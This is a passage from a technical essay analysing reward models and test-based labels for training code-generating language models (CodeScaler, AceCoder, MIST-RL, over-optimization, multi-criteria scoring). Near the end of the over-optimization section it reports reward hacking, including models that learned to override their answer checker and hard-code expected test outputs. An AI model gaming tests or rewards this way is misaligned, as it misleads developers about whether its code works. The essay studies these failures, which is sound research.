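The DeepCoder version did better on all three benchmarks, and the KodCode version trailed rStarCoder's own tests on two of them. This supports the claim that verified tests make better labels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the tests, because the two collections also contain different problems and the programs came from two policies trained on different collections. The comparison also omits MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises on which the DeepCoder version scored 73.07, against 75.79 for rStarCoder's own tests in the same setting.

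In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept the DeepCoder tests but counted any program that passed more than 70% of them as a winner. They compared these looser labels with the original ones in reinforcement learning and in best-of-8 selection.

| Benchmark | Policy training, strict labels | Policy training, pass-ratio labels | Best-of-8, strict labels | Best-of-8, pass-ratio labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
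| LiveCodeBench | 24.80 | 24.20 | 41.29 | 40.84 |
| CodeContests | 33.94 | 35.04 | 36.82 | 35.88 |
| MBPP | 75.90 | 71.09 | 80.09 | 79.64 |
| CodeForces | 19.61 | 21.44 | 13.33 | 13.28 |
| Average | 38.56 | 37.94 | 42.88 | 42.41 |

The paper concludes that strict labels are better in both uses. In best-of-8 selection, they lead on all four benchmarks, but by less than one point on each. In policy training, the results are mixed. Pass-ratio labels do better on CodeContests and CodeForces, and strict labels have the higher average only because they lead by 4.81 points on MBPP. Without MBPP, the averages would be 26.12 for strict labels and 26.89 for pass-ratio labels. On this evidence, a developer who mainly cares about contest problems could reasonably choose pass-ratio labels.

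Zhu and colleagues suggest that programs with high pass ratios may contain hidden errors because the tests are incomplete. But if the tests are correct, a program that passes 90% of them has an error that the other 10% already reveal. Hidden errors are a problem for programs that pass every test, and strict labels accept those programs too. The experiment also doesn't test AceCoder's rule, which uses a threshold of 80%, requires a lead of more than 40 points and excludes losing programs with a pass rate of zero.

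### How gaps in the tests become label noise

Suppose a bug shows up on 5% of the inputs a test writer might choose. The chance that every test misses it is 44% with 16 independent tests (0.95^16) and 8% with 50.

Real tests are rarely independent. In *MIST-RL*, a separate project from CodeScaler, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 20 tests for each HumanEval+ problem. The first five or so accounted for more than 85% of the whole suite's mutation score, and about 60% of the later assertions checked logic whose mutants earlier tests had already caught. A program that passes 16 such tests has therefore passed far fewer than 16 separate checks.

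If the expected results are right, missing tests cannot make a correct program lose to an incorrect one, because the correct program passes every test and neither rule can make such a program the loser. But missing tests do remove useful pairs, since the buggy program can't lose to the fast one if no test exposes its bug. They also let the buggy program win against programs with more obvious faults, which raises its score. The order in such a pair may be right, but the label doesn't record that the winner has a bug.

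A pair can be reversed only if the correct program fails its tests, for example because of a wrong expected result, a missing package or a time limit that is too short. The effect depends on whether these errors are random. Suppose 10% of the labels are reversed at random among pairs that the model can't tell apart. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the model gives the better program a 90% chance of winning, which is a score gap of 2.2. The gap is smaller than with clean labels, but the order is still right. If the tests always reject the same correct behavior, however, the model learns the wrong order, and more data of the same kind won't fix it.

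Tests written by language models have systematic gaps. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, collected 14,320 tests from four models, including GPT-5.4, for 895 complex Java functions. Where a null input (a missing value) was relevant, the tests included one only 34.8% of the time. The figures were 38.8% for empty inputs and 23.8% for negative numbers, compared with more than 93% on average for true-or-false values. The tests also rarely checked error-handling code. A reward model trained on labels from such tests would get few pairs in which the winner handles an empty list properly and the loser doesn't. These were real Java functions, though, so the rates may differ for the short Python problems in AceCoder.

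Shi and colleagues also found that 19.7% of the tests failed to compile or run successfully, and that 15.6% of those failures, or about 3% of all the tests, involved a wrong expected result. A test with a wrong expected result can still raise coverage, because the program executes the same lines whether or not that result is right.

Some code is harder to cover with tests than other code. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025), a single model-written test covered an average of 17.48% of the branches in a set of complex functions, compared with 69.77% on TestEval, an older benchmark. Even tests with full coverage can miss most bugs. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* found suites with 100% coverage and a mutation score of only 4%, meaning they caught 4% of the bugs deliberately added to the code. KodCode requires its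 tests to reach 100% branch coverage, but Zhu and colleagues warn in their work on CodeScaler that this doesn't make the tests complete.

A reward model that takes only the problem and the program as input can't provide any of this information, because it returns the same score whichever tests a developer has run. The training label doesn't contain it either. A win on five weak tests counts as much as a win on 50 strong ones, unless the developer weights the pairs differently.

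### Rewarding a model for writing tests

Coverage can be measured when the model's output is itself a set of tests. In *RM-RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that uses the source code and the new tests to predict whether the enlarged suite will compile and run, whether the new tests will increase coverage, and whether they will increase the share of mutants caught. Developers can use it to judge many candidate tests without running them. But it only predicts the results of running them, and a predicted increase in coverage doesn't show which inputs are still missing.

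Other projects use coverage as a reward for training the test writer. *Ockhamareto* (2026) describes two of them: TestCTRL, which optimizes a learned coverage reward, and TestDecision, which rewards each test for the coverage it adds to the tests before it. TestDecision's reward discourages repetition, but it can stop rewarding new tests too early. In the exercise with the two numbers, the tests with targets 9 and 100 already execute every line and branch of the buggy program. A test with the list 3, 3 is the one that reveals the bug, but it would receive no reward because it adds no coverage. A coverage reward also doesn't depend on the expected result, so a test that runs the code and checks almost nothing can receive the full reward.

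MIST-RL rewards tests for catching mutants instead. The model writes one test at a time, and each test gets credit only for mutants that no earlier test has caught:

```
reward = failure penalty               if the test does not pass

on the original program
       = -(redundancy penalty)         if it catches no new mutant
       = a × assertion quality
         + b × weight of new mutants   otherwise
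```

The constants a and b set the balance between the last two terms. Mutants in more complex parts of the code have greater weight. Assertion quality is a rough score that is higher for exact comparisons than for vague checks. It has an upper limit so that the model can't gain by piling up assertions. The redundancy penalty grows exponentially with the test's position in the sequence. A failed test ends the sequence. The total for the suite is the sum of the rewards divided by the square root of the number of valid tests.

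Suppose every mutant has a weight of 1, b is 1 and assertion quality doesn't count. The first test catches two mutants, the second catches only one of those two, and the third catches a new one. With a redundancy penalty of 0.2, the rewards are 2, −0.2 and 1, and the total is 2.8 / √3 = 1.62. Without the second test, the total would be 3 / √2 = 2.12, so the model scores higher by leaving that test out.

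The MIST-RL team compared their model with CodeRM-8B, an earlier model trained to write tests, and with the larger general-purpose model Qwen3-14B.

| Benchmark | Model | Tests per problem | Pass on the original program (%) | Mutants caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | CodeRM-8B | 7.61 | 70.61 | 45.53 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3-14B | 5.12 | 74.31 | 58.69 |
| HumanEval+ | MIST-RL | 6.14 | 74.86 | 74.03 |
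| MBPP+ | CodeRM-8B | 6.55 | 72.67 | 61.08 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen3-14B | 4.35 | 80.24 | 66.50 |
| MBPP+ | MIST-RL | 5.17 | 77.54 | 70.27 |

The abstract of *MIST-RL* reports a 28.5% higher mutation score with 19.3% fewer tests. Both figures are relative to CodeRM-8B on HumanEval+, and the score gain is in percentage points. On MBPP+ the gain is 9.2 points over CodeRM-8B and 3.8 over Qwen3-14B, which also used fewer tests than MIST-RL. MIST-RL's tests pass on the original program only about 75% to 78% of the time. This is a serious weakness if the tests are used as labels, because tests that fail on correct code are the ones that can reverse a pair.

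The reward also depends on the original program being correct. Suppose the model writes tests for the buggy program, and one of the mutants changes `!=` to `>=`, which lets a number be paired with itself. For the list 3, 3 and the target 6, the buggy program returns nothing and the mutant returns 3 and 3. A test that expects no pair passes on the buggy program and catches the mutant, so it earns a reward. A test that expects the right answer fails on the buggy program and gets the failure penalty. The reward works as intended if the original is a verified solution, but on unverified code it would train the model to write tests that expect the wrong output.

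*Ockhamareto* also rewards each test for the mutants it newly catches, and it explicitly penalizes the number of tests. It assigns each test's reward only to that test's tokens, so a good test doesn't raise the reward of a useless one. The training reward and the evaluation metric use the same pool of mutants, so some of the measured improvement could come from learning what these mutants look like. A test that catches a real bug but no new mutant would also seem redundant.

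Shi and colleagues measure tests more specifically. For each function, they list the boundary inputs, branches and results that tests ought to check, and report how many of each the tests cover. To measure how well tests check results, they count only mutants caught by an assertion, not those that merely crash. A developer could see from this that a suite never tries an empty list, which a single mutation score wouldn't show. However, this checklist comes from the function's own code. If the programmer forgot a case, as with the duplicates in the buggy program, the code may not show that a test should cover it.

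The most direct way to judge a model that writes tests is to train a policy on its tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this with ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, a model trained to write both programs and tests. Training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with these tests as the reward improved it about as much as training with ground-truth labels. Model-written tests can therefore be good enough for training, at least for this policy and these problems, but the comparison can't detect faults that the ground-truth tests also miss.

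### Labels from a judge instead of tests

Developers can also create labels without running tests. *CodeRM-NT* (Xia, Zhang and Sun, 2026) collects them with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and uses the results to estimate the value of earlier choices. A language model judge guides the search, and the reward model learns to estimate functional correctness from the resulting values.

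The team trained five policies with this reward model and compared them with the same policies trained on synthetic unit tests. Each policy's average success across six benchmarks was 0.1 to 1.0 points higher with the reward model. The model card's claim that CodeRM-NT "consistently outperforms" synthetic tests is true of these five averages, but in the 30 individual comparisons it was ahead in 19, level in 3 and behind in 8. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the strongest of the five policies, success rose from 50.3% to 52.1% on LiveCodeBench but fell from 25.7% to 22.3% on the hard part of BigCodeBench.

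With these labels, "better" means preferred by the judge. A judge that reads the code might notice the duplicate bug even though no test covers it. It might also approve the buggy program because the code looks tidy and familiar, with no test result to contradict it. The comparison was with synthetic tests, so a small average gain shows that a judge can replace weak tests in training, but not that it can replace tests as reliable as DeepCoder's.

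## How reliably does a scalar score pick out correct programs?

The best learned scores pick out a correct program much more often than random choice does, but they miss many correct programs that a perfect chooser would find. One learned score has worked better than test results as a training reward, while others have worked worse. Choosing among programs is easier than guiding training, because the score only has to rank programs that the policy has already written. A training reward also changes what the policy writes next, so a scoring mistake that rarely matters at first can become common as the policy learns to exploit it.

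### Choosing one program out of 64

Zeng and colleagues tested 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of AceCodeRM, the reward model from the AceCoder project. Three policies each wrote 64 programs per problem, and the reward model chose one. The table gives the larger version's results, averaged over nine test sets based on HumanEval, MBPP, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. The single answer comes from greedy decoding, in which the policy always takes the most probable next token. A perfect chooser succeeds whenever at least one of the 64 programs passes.

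| Policy | Single greedy answer | Random pick from 64 | AceCodeRM-32B's pick | Perfect chooser | Share of possible gain over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.8 | 22.4 | 41.7 | 60.3 | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | 36.4 | 49.8 | 72.3 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 55.2 | 51.0 | 59.2 | 78.9 | 17% |

The reward model gained 8.9 of a possible 31.4 points for Llama (about 28%) and 4.0 of a possible 23.7 for Qwen (about 17%). The share was smaller for stronger policies, perhaps because their wrong programs look more like correct ones, but three policies are too few to establish a trend.

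To get 64 different programs, the policy has to choose its tokens more randomly, which makes the average program worse than the greedy one. Part of the improvement from the reward model's selection only offsets this loss. If the gain is measured from a random pick rather than the greedy program, AceCodeRM achieves 37% of the possible gain for Llama and 29% for Qwen. On HumanEval, Qwen's greedy program is correct 91.5% of the time, slightly more often than the reward model's pick, at 89.6%.

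The ceiling is also a little too high, because a policy with 64 attempts has many chances to write a wrong program that passes weak tests. For Llama, a perfect chooser would reach 92.1% on MBPP with the original tests but 82.3% on MBPP-Plus, which has harder ones. Some of the gain that the reward model seems to miss on the original tests therefore comes from counting wrong programs as correct.

The abstract of the AceCoder paper reports larger gains than the table, about 10 points for Llama and 5 for Qwen from best-of-32 sampling. The paper's averages for 32 samples are 8.7 and 4.4. The larger figures seem to come from taking the best result on each benchmark separately, across both reward models and all three sample sizes. A user has to choose one reward model and one sample size in advance, so the lower figures are the better guide.

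General-purpose reward models did worse than AceCodeRM. Zeng and colleagues had three of them choose among 16 programs written by Llama. The best, Skywork-Gemma-27B, averaged 42.5%, only 1.6 points above Llama's greedy answer, while InternLM2-RM-8B scored below the greedy answer at 37.3%. AceCodeRM, a smaller model than Skywork-Gemma-27B, reached 47.7% on the same task.

### Why extra samples help so little

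Going from 16 to 64 samples quadrupled the sampling compute but raised AceCodeRM-32B's average by only 1.0 point for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen. Extra samples mostly help on problems that the policy rarely solves, where the one correct program has to outscore a growing number of wrong ones.

Under the bell curves used earlier for CodeScaler's scores, a correct program beats a single wrong one about 89% of the time. By a rough calculation from the same curves, if only one program in eight is correct, it has the top score about 62% of the time. If only one in 64 is correct, this falls to about 28%, because some of the 63 wrong programs are likely to have unusually high scores. Choosing at random would find the correct program 12.5% and 1.6% of the time, respectively.

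The same calculation helps to interpret the 79.8% top-choice accuracy that Zhu and colleagues report for CodeScaler within groups of programs for the same problem. If four of eight programs are correct, the top choice should be correct about 96% of the time. But the scorer can't affect the result when the programs in a group are all correct or all incorrect. The 79.8% could therefore come from a good scorer given many groups with no correct program, or from a mediocre one given many groups in which every program is correct.

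### Training a policy on the score

Zeng and colleagues also trained each of three starting models twice with reinforcement learning, once using AceCodeRM-7B's score as the reward and once using a pass-or-fail reward from the tests. They used the hardest quarter of the AceCoder problems, with some preference for problems where the sampled programs' results varied most. The success rates are averages over the same nine test sets.

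| Starting model | Before training | Learned reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |

The differences are small for the two models that had already learned to follow instructions, and with one run for each combination, they could easily be due to chance. For the base model, the test reward leads by 3.2 points. Little of that lead comes from HumanEval, where the learned reward raised success from 61.6% to 83.5% and the test reward raised it to 84.1%. On LiveCodeBench, the learned reward lowered success from 28.7% to 25.7%, while the test reward left it almost unchanged. On the main completion tasks of BigCodeBench, which require calls to many software libraries, the learned reward lowered success from 45.8% to 41.9%, and the test reward raised it to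 48.6%.

Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which the policy learned to raise its score without writing better programs. That is plausible, but the success rates alone can't confirm it, because AceCodeRM may instead be less accurate on programs from a base model, since its training pairs came from an instruction-tuned model.

Zhu and colleagues later obtained a better result with CodeScaler. They trained Qwen3 base models of two sizes on the 24,000 DeepCoder problems and averaged success over LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and CodeForces.

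| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| Tests, pass or fail | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

CodeScaler beat the tests by 1.55 points with the smaller policy and 4.23 with the larger one, while Skywork and AceCodeRM did worse than the tests with both. CodeScaler also beat the tests when the policies trained on KodCode or rStarCoder problems, by 0.64 to 2.18 points. Across the three problem collections, two policy sizes and four benchmarks, CodeScaler did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. This consistency is hard to attribute to luck, even though each case was run only once.

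However, the gain of 4.23 points may be partly due to a weak baseline. On MBPP, the larger policy trained with DeepCoder's tests reached only 75.45%, slightly below the smaller policy's 76.01%. The larger policy reached 78.39% when trained on KodCode, whose tests are less reliable. Without MBPP, CodeScaler's advantage for the larger policy is about 3.6 points.

### Is a denser signal the reason?

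Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's advantage to its finer-grained score, which they call a denser signal. Even when every program in a group fails, the scores differ, so the policy can still learn to favor the more promising ones.

This helps only if the higher-scoring failures are closer to a correct solution. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a different dense reward, the pass rate, with a pass-or-fail reward. They trained three models with GRPO, and one of them also with a second algorithm, keeping the other training settings the same. The pass rate gave a dense signal, with three or more distinct reward values in 77.5% of the groups that had any difference in reward. Yet it did not reliably improve the final policies. Qwen3-4B scored 46.4% with the pass-or-fail reward and 44.2% with the pass rate.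 With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and GRPO, the pass rate sped up early learning but finished only 0.3 points ahead, and it did worse when each policy had 16 attempts at a problem.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the poor match between the pass rate and progress toward a correct program. In the exercise with the two numbers, a useless program that always returns nothing passes two of the four tests, because those two expect nothing. The fast program with the wrong variable name in its return line passes only the same two tests, so both programs get a reward of 0.5, even though the second is one word away from being correct. When no program in a group passes every test, the updates from such partial successes can point in different directions and largely cancel out.

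A dense reward is therefore not enough. CodeScaler's score may still track progress better than the pass rate, since a model that takes the code as input might give the second program a higher score for needing only a small repair. The experiments don't separate this explanation from several others. CodeScaler may have learned patterns of correct code that lead it to give low scores to incorrect programs that pass the tests. It also started from Skywork's reward model, so it may have benefited from that model's training on general preference data. To measure the effect of density, a researcher could round CodeScaler's scores to 0 or 1 and train another policy with everything else unchanged.

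A reward can also outperform tests without measuring correctness. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) covers DiffuCoder, a diffusion model that writes a program by repeatedly refining the whole text. With a reward from static checks, which don't run the program, the model scored 67.1% on HumanEval, compared with 53.9% with a reward from tests. On MBPP and LiveCodeBench, the static checks led by less than one point. When a policy rarely passes any tests, a reward for avoiding obvious defects may give it more to learn from.

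### CodeScaler still depends on tests

Zhu and colleagues describe CodeScaler as enabling training without test cases. The policy training uses none, but CodeScaler's own training depended on them. Test results determined the labels of its training pairs and were also the reward in the reinforcement learning run that produced the programs.

The full method therefore runs reinforcement learning with tests, trains a reward model on the resulting programs, and then runs reinforcement learning again from the original base model. The baseline gets only one round of reinforcement learning. A closer comparison would give the baseline enough extra training to match the compute used in the method's other two steps.

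In the DeepCoder experiments, CodeScaler scores programs for the same problems it was trained on, so some of its success there could come from memorizing what their correct solutions look like. Memorization can't explain all of it, since CodeScaler also helped on the KodCode and rStarCoder collections. But the larger policy gained only about 2 points on those, roughly half as much as on DeepCoder.

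In practice, a developer can reuse the reward model on problems that have no tests. Zhu and colleagues added 20,000 new problems written by a language model to the DeepCoder problems and trained the smaller policy with CodeScaler's score alone. The policy's average rose to 39.60, 14.64 points above the untrained model. Training on the DeepCoder problems alone gave 38.56, so the new problems added only about one point.

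### Two training runs that went wrong

Training on the same enlarged problem set went badly with the other two reward models. With Skywork's score as the reward, the policy's responses grew extremely long, the scores dropped rapidly, and training collapsed. Zhu and colleagues therefore report the best version saved before the collapse, which averaged 30.98 and would have been hard for a developer to identify without tests.

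The run with AceCodeRM didn't collapse, but the policy's performance declined throughout training. Its reported average was 32.43, slightly below the 33.19 it had reached on the DeepCoder problems alone. The untrained model averages 24.96, so the policy must have improved early and lost some of the gain later.

The Skywork and AceCodeRM runs failed in different ways. In typical reward hacking, the score keeps rising while the programs get worse. In the Skywork run, the score fell too, which looks more like unstable training than a policy exploiting its reward. The AceCodeRM run fits the usual pattern better, but confirming that would require the scores from the same period. CodeScaler's syntax check and softplus mapping may explain part of the contrast with these runs, but even with both added, Skywork averaged only about 32.0 on the DeepCoder problems, compared with CodeScaler's 38.56.

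### Nearly correct programs and deliberately altered ones

Most reward models have trouble with small differences in correctness. The benchmark by Paul and colleagues includes 37 pairs of programs that pass most, but not all, of their tests. Of the reward models they tested, only the larger Themis models and a few others could reliably tell degrees of partial correctness apart. With so few pairs, a model that guesses could easily get 60% right, but the weakness appeared in many models.

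For AceCodeRM, one explanation is that AceCoder's rule never pairs a correct program with a nearly correct one. These near misses matter a great deal in practice because a strong policy produces many of them.

Paul and colleagues also tested how well reward models rank longer lists. For each contest problem, they collected 40 programs in each of C++, Java and Python, written by a mix of open models, and ran them on tests. Hits@10 usually means the share of problems for which at least one fully correct program is among the ten highest scores. Rank correlation compares the whole order with the test results, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. In another test, they used pairs of one correct and one incorrect program, altered with tricks known to fool automatic judges. Guessing would get 50% of these pairs right. The table shows the results for Python.

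| Reward model | Hits@10 (%) | Rank correlation | Accuracy on altered pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 97.44 | 0.50 | 83.02 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 96.26 | 0.44 | 74.54 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 96.43 | 0.44 | 75.43 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 91.41 | 0.39 | 57.65 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 86.76 | 0.22 | 53.14 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 35.46 | −0.01 | 63.02 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 22.34 | 0.34 | 64.76 |

Skywork's model puts a correct program in the top ten for more than 91% of the problems, but on altered pairs it does only a little better than guessing. CodeScaler scores 5 points higher on the top-ten measure and almost 18 points higher on altered pairs, so a developer who tested only on ordinary programs would see little difference between the two models. Even CodeScaler gets about one in four altered pairs wrong.

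Hits@10 is also a lenient measure. If 10 of the 40 programs are correct, a random order puts at least one of them in the top ten about 96% of the time. If only one is correct, the chance is 25%. High values are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many programs were correct, but very low values are more informative. The results for Themis-RM-32B imply that at least 97% of the problems had a correct program, so a random order should score at least 24%. AceCodeRM-32B scored less than that, so it must often give its highest scores to wrong programs, even though its ranking of the whole list correlates moderately with the test results.

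AceCodeRM did much better when it chose among programs from a single policy. The lists from Paul and colleagues mix programs from several policies, which differ in style as well as correctness. A reward model trained on programs from one policy may confuse style with correctness, although the two tests also used different problems, which could explain the poor result.

### Which test predicts success in training?

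Zhu and colleagues report how well five reward models perform in best-of-8 selection and as training rewards for Qwen3-8B-Base. The table also includes Python accuracy on altered pairs from Paul and colleagues.

| Reward model | Success in best-of-8 selection | Accuracy on altered pairs | Success after policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler-8B | 44.15 | 75.43 | 38.56 |
| CodeScaler-4B | 39.82 | 74.19 | 37.20 |
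| CodeScaler-1.7B | 38.16 | 64.97 | 35.40 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 40.48 | 63.02 | 33.19 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 41.17 | 57.65 | 29.33 |

Best-of-8 selection predicts the training results poorly. The smallest CodeScaler is the worst of the five models at choosing programs, 3 points behind Skywork, but it leads Skywork by 6 points when used as a training reward. Ranking the five models by accuracy on altered pairs gives the same order as ranking them by training results.

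This makes sense, because training pushes a policy toward whatever raises its score, and a reward model that can be tricked offers more ways to raise it. But the comparison covers only five models, three of them from one family. The syntax check and softplus mapping may also have helped the CodeScaler models in training. On altered pairs in Java, AceCodeRM-7B beats the smallest CodeScaler, so the match isn't perfect in every language. The best-of-8 figures are also uncertain, since the CodeScaler paper gives 42.88 for its largest model in another comparison. Even so, these results are a good reason to test a reward model on altered programs before training with it, since the test takes much less compute than a training run.

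### Over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is pushed hard toward a learned score, using general text rather than code. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, in place of human judgments. They used this model to label pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and then selected responses or trained policies with the smaller models' scores. The true score rose at first, then fell while the learned score kept rising. Over-optimization is this second phase.

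They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of selected responses has moved from the original policy's. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

```
KL = ln(n) - (n - 1)/n
d  = square root of KL

best-of-n:               true score = d × (a - b × d)
reinforcement learning:  true score = d × (a - b × ln(d))
```

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method, and the original policy has a true score of zero. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-n. The true score then peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which means choosing among about 148 responses. It is 0.99 with 64 responses and 0.66 with 60,000. The real constants for a code reward model would be different, but the calculation shows how choosing the best of 64 samples could look harmless even if much stronger optimization with the same reward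 model would lower the true score.

Random errors alone wouldn't produce this decline. Suppose the learned score equals the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 4 points above average then has a true score 2 points above average, on average. Its learned score overstates its quality because selecting for high scores partly selects for lucky errors, but the true score still improves. The true score falls only if the errors get worse among the highest-scoring responses, for example because the policy has found a kind of response that never appeared in the reward model's training data. CodeScaler's extra training pairs, with solutions to the wrong problem, are meant to cover one such kind.

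Larger reward models and more training data both reduced over-optimization. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the original policy had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the true score at a given distance from that policy, although they warned that this result could depend on the training settings. Zhu and colleagues report that the same kind of penalty stabilized their training. Both findings may be right, because a developer without tests may not know when to stop training, and the penalty could help in that case.

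AceCoder's best-of-N results don't clearly show over-optimization. When the smaller AceCodeRM chose among Llama's programs on MBPP, success fell from 76.5% with 16 samples to 76.2% with 32 and 74.6% with 64. That drop is about seven problems, and on HumanEval success rose from 77.4% to 81.7% over the same range. The clearer problems appeared in reinforcement learning, perhaps because it can move a policy much further than best-of-64 does.

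Researchers can study reward over-optimization more thoroughly in code, because they can run programs on hidden tests throughout training. Gao and colleagues had to use a reward model as the ground truth because human labels were too expensive. Varying the size of a code reward model and the number of its training pairs would show when the test results begin to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao's study found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. Such a law would be especially useful for code, where verified problems are scarce.

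Policies can exploit tests as well as learned scores. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models trained in an environment that allowed cheating learned to override the program that checked their answers. On HumanEval, they then cheated by writing the expected results of the visible tests into their code. Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests showed signs of such tricks. Hidden tests would catch this, but a reward model has no comparable protection unless its developers run the programs it chooses. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends execution as the main reward wherever tests are available. It reserves learned preferences for secondary goals and recommends counting them, where possible, only when the program works.

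## Can one number stand for several qualities at once?

The score described so far predicts only whether a program is correct. It can also account for speed, memory use and readability if someone decides how to trade them against each other. If a team agrees that one second of running time is worth five points of maintainability, it can subtract five times the running time in seconds from the maintainability score. The resulting number ranks any two programs in the order the team wants.

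One number can also represent a stricter rule, in which correctness always comes first and speed only breaks ties. This is called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only if the first letters match. If there are 16 tests and the speed score is at least 0 and below 1, adding the speed score to the number of tests passed produces this order. Even a very fast program that passes 15 tests scores below 16, the lowest possible score for a program that passes all 16.

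A single score becomes a problem if nobody has settled the trade-off between qualities, if the trade-off differs between users, or if it influenced the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input. People do weigh the qualities differently. In *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025) reviewed 109 papers and held two workshops with software practitioners. Security was the most common subject in the papers, at 33.6%, against 17.2% for maintainability, but the practitioners put maintainability and readability first.

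### Pareto dominance

One program Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

In the exercise with the two numbers, the fast program dominates the buggy one because it is correct and uses about the same time and memory. Any sensible way of combining correctness, time and memory ranks it higher. Neither the fast program nor the slow one dominates the other, because the fast one takes less time but uses more memory.

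### Labels from two criteria

Take a quick program and a clear program for the same problem. Labelers compare them many times. A share p of the labels comes from people who judge speed, the rest comes from people who judge readability, and the data record only which program won. If g is the quick program's score minus the clear program's score, the average Bradley-Terry loss and its slope are:

```
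loss  = -p × ln sigmoid(g) - (1 - p) × ln sigmoid(-g)
slope = sigmoid(g) - p
```

The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, so sigmoid(g) = p and g = ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Share of labels based on speed | Best-fitting gap, quick minus clear |
|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 2.20 |

The gap between the two programs' scores depends only on the mix of labels. It is the same whether the quick program is 5% faster or 100 times faster, as long as the people judging speed always pick it. A developer who buys more readability labels could therefore reverse the programs' ranking without intending to change how much speed counts. The score also doesn't show whether labelers used different criteria or made mistakes. A 90-to-10 mix of criteria gives the same gap, 2.20, as the earlier example in which 10% of the labels were reversed at random.

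### Three criteria that form a circle

With three criteria, the labels may not support any ranking at all. Here are three correct programs, none of which dominates another:

| Program | Running time | Memory | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 s | 300 MB | 70 |
| B | 2 s | 100 MB | 60 |
| C | 3 s | 200 MB | 80 |

Suppose three programs rank A, B, C on speed; B, C, A on memory use; and C, A, B on maintainability. If each criterion supplies a third of the labels for every pair, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a cycle can arise even when every judge is consistent. A result in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) implies that there must be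 a cycle whenever no option beats all the others by majority.

To match a two-thirds win rate, the Bradley-Terry model needs a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. But the gaps from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A must add up to zero, so they can't all be 0.69. The best fit gives all three programs the same score and every comparison a probability of 50%. The average loss is then 0.693, the same as guessing. A model that stored a separate probability for each pair would reach 0.637.

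Equal scores are defensible if the three criteria matter equally. But three identical programs would also get equal scores, so a user who cares mostly about memory can't tell from the scores that B is the best choice. In practice the three scores would still differ slightly, and best-of-3 selection would pick one program for no good reason.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) objects that a single winner can't represent a lack of consensus. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, a maximal lottery, which is a random choice with probabilities set so that no other choice beats it on average. Here it would pick each program a third of the time. That may suit a chatbot with many users, but a developer who needs one program would probably get more from seeing the three measurements.

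### A balanced program that no weighted sum selects

Even without a learned score, the usual way of combining criteria can rule out a reasonable program. Suppose three programs have these values for speed and readability, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Program | Speed | Readability | Weighted sum, with weight w on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 0 | w |
| Clear | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

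The balanced program is more readable than the quick one and faster than the clear one, so neither dominates it. But the other two programs have weighted scores of w and 1 − w, which can't both be below 0.5, so at least one always beats the balanced program's 0.4. A user who can't accept a zero on either scale would want the balanced program, but no choice of weights selects it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) states the general rule that a weighted sum never favors solutions in the concave parts of a Pareto front, where the front bends inward.

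This limitation applies to weighted sums, not to all single-number scores. Scoring each program by the lower of its two values gives 0, 0 and 0.4, so the balanced program scores highest. Someone still has to decide that a program should be judged by its weakest quality.

### Training on mixed labels amounts to a vote

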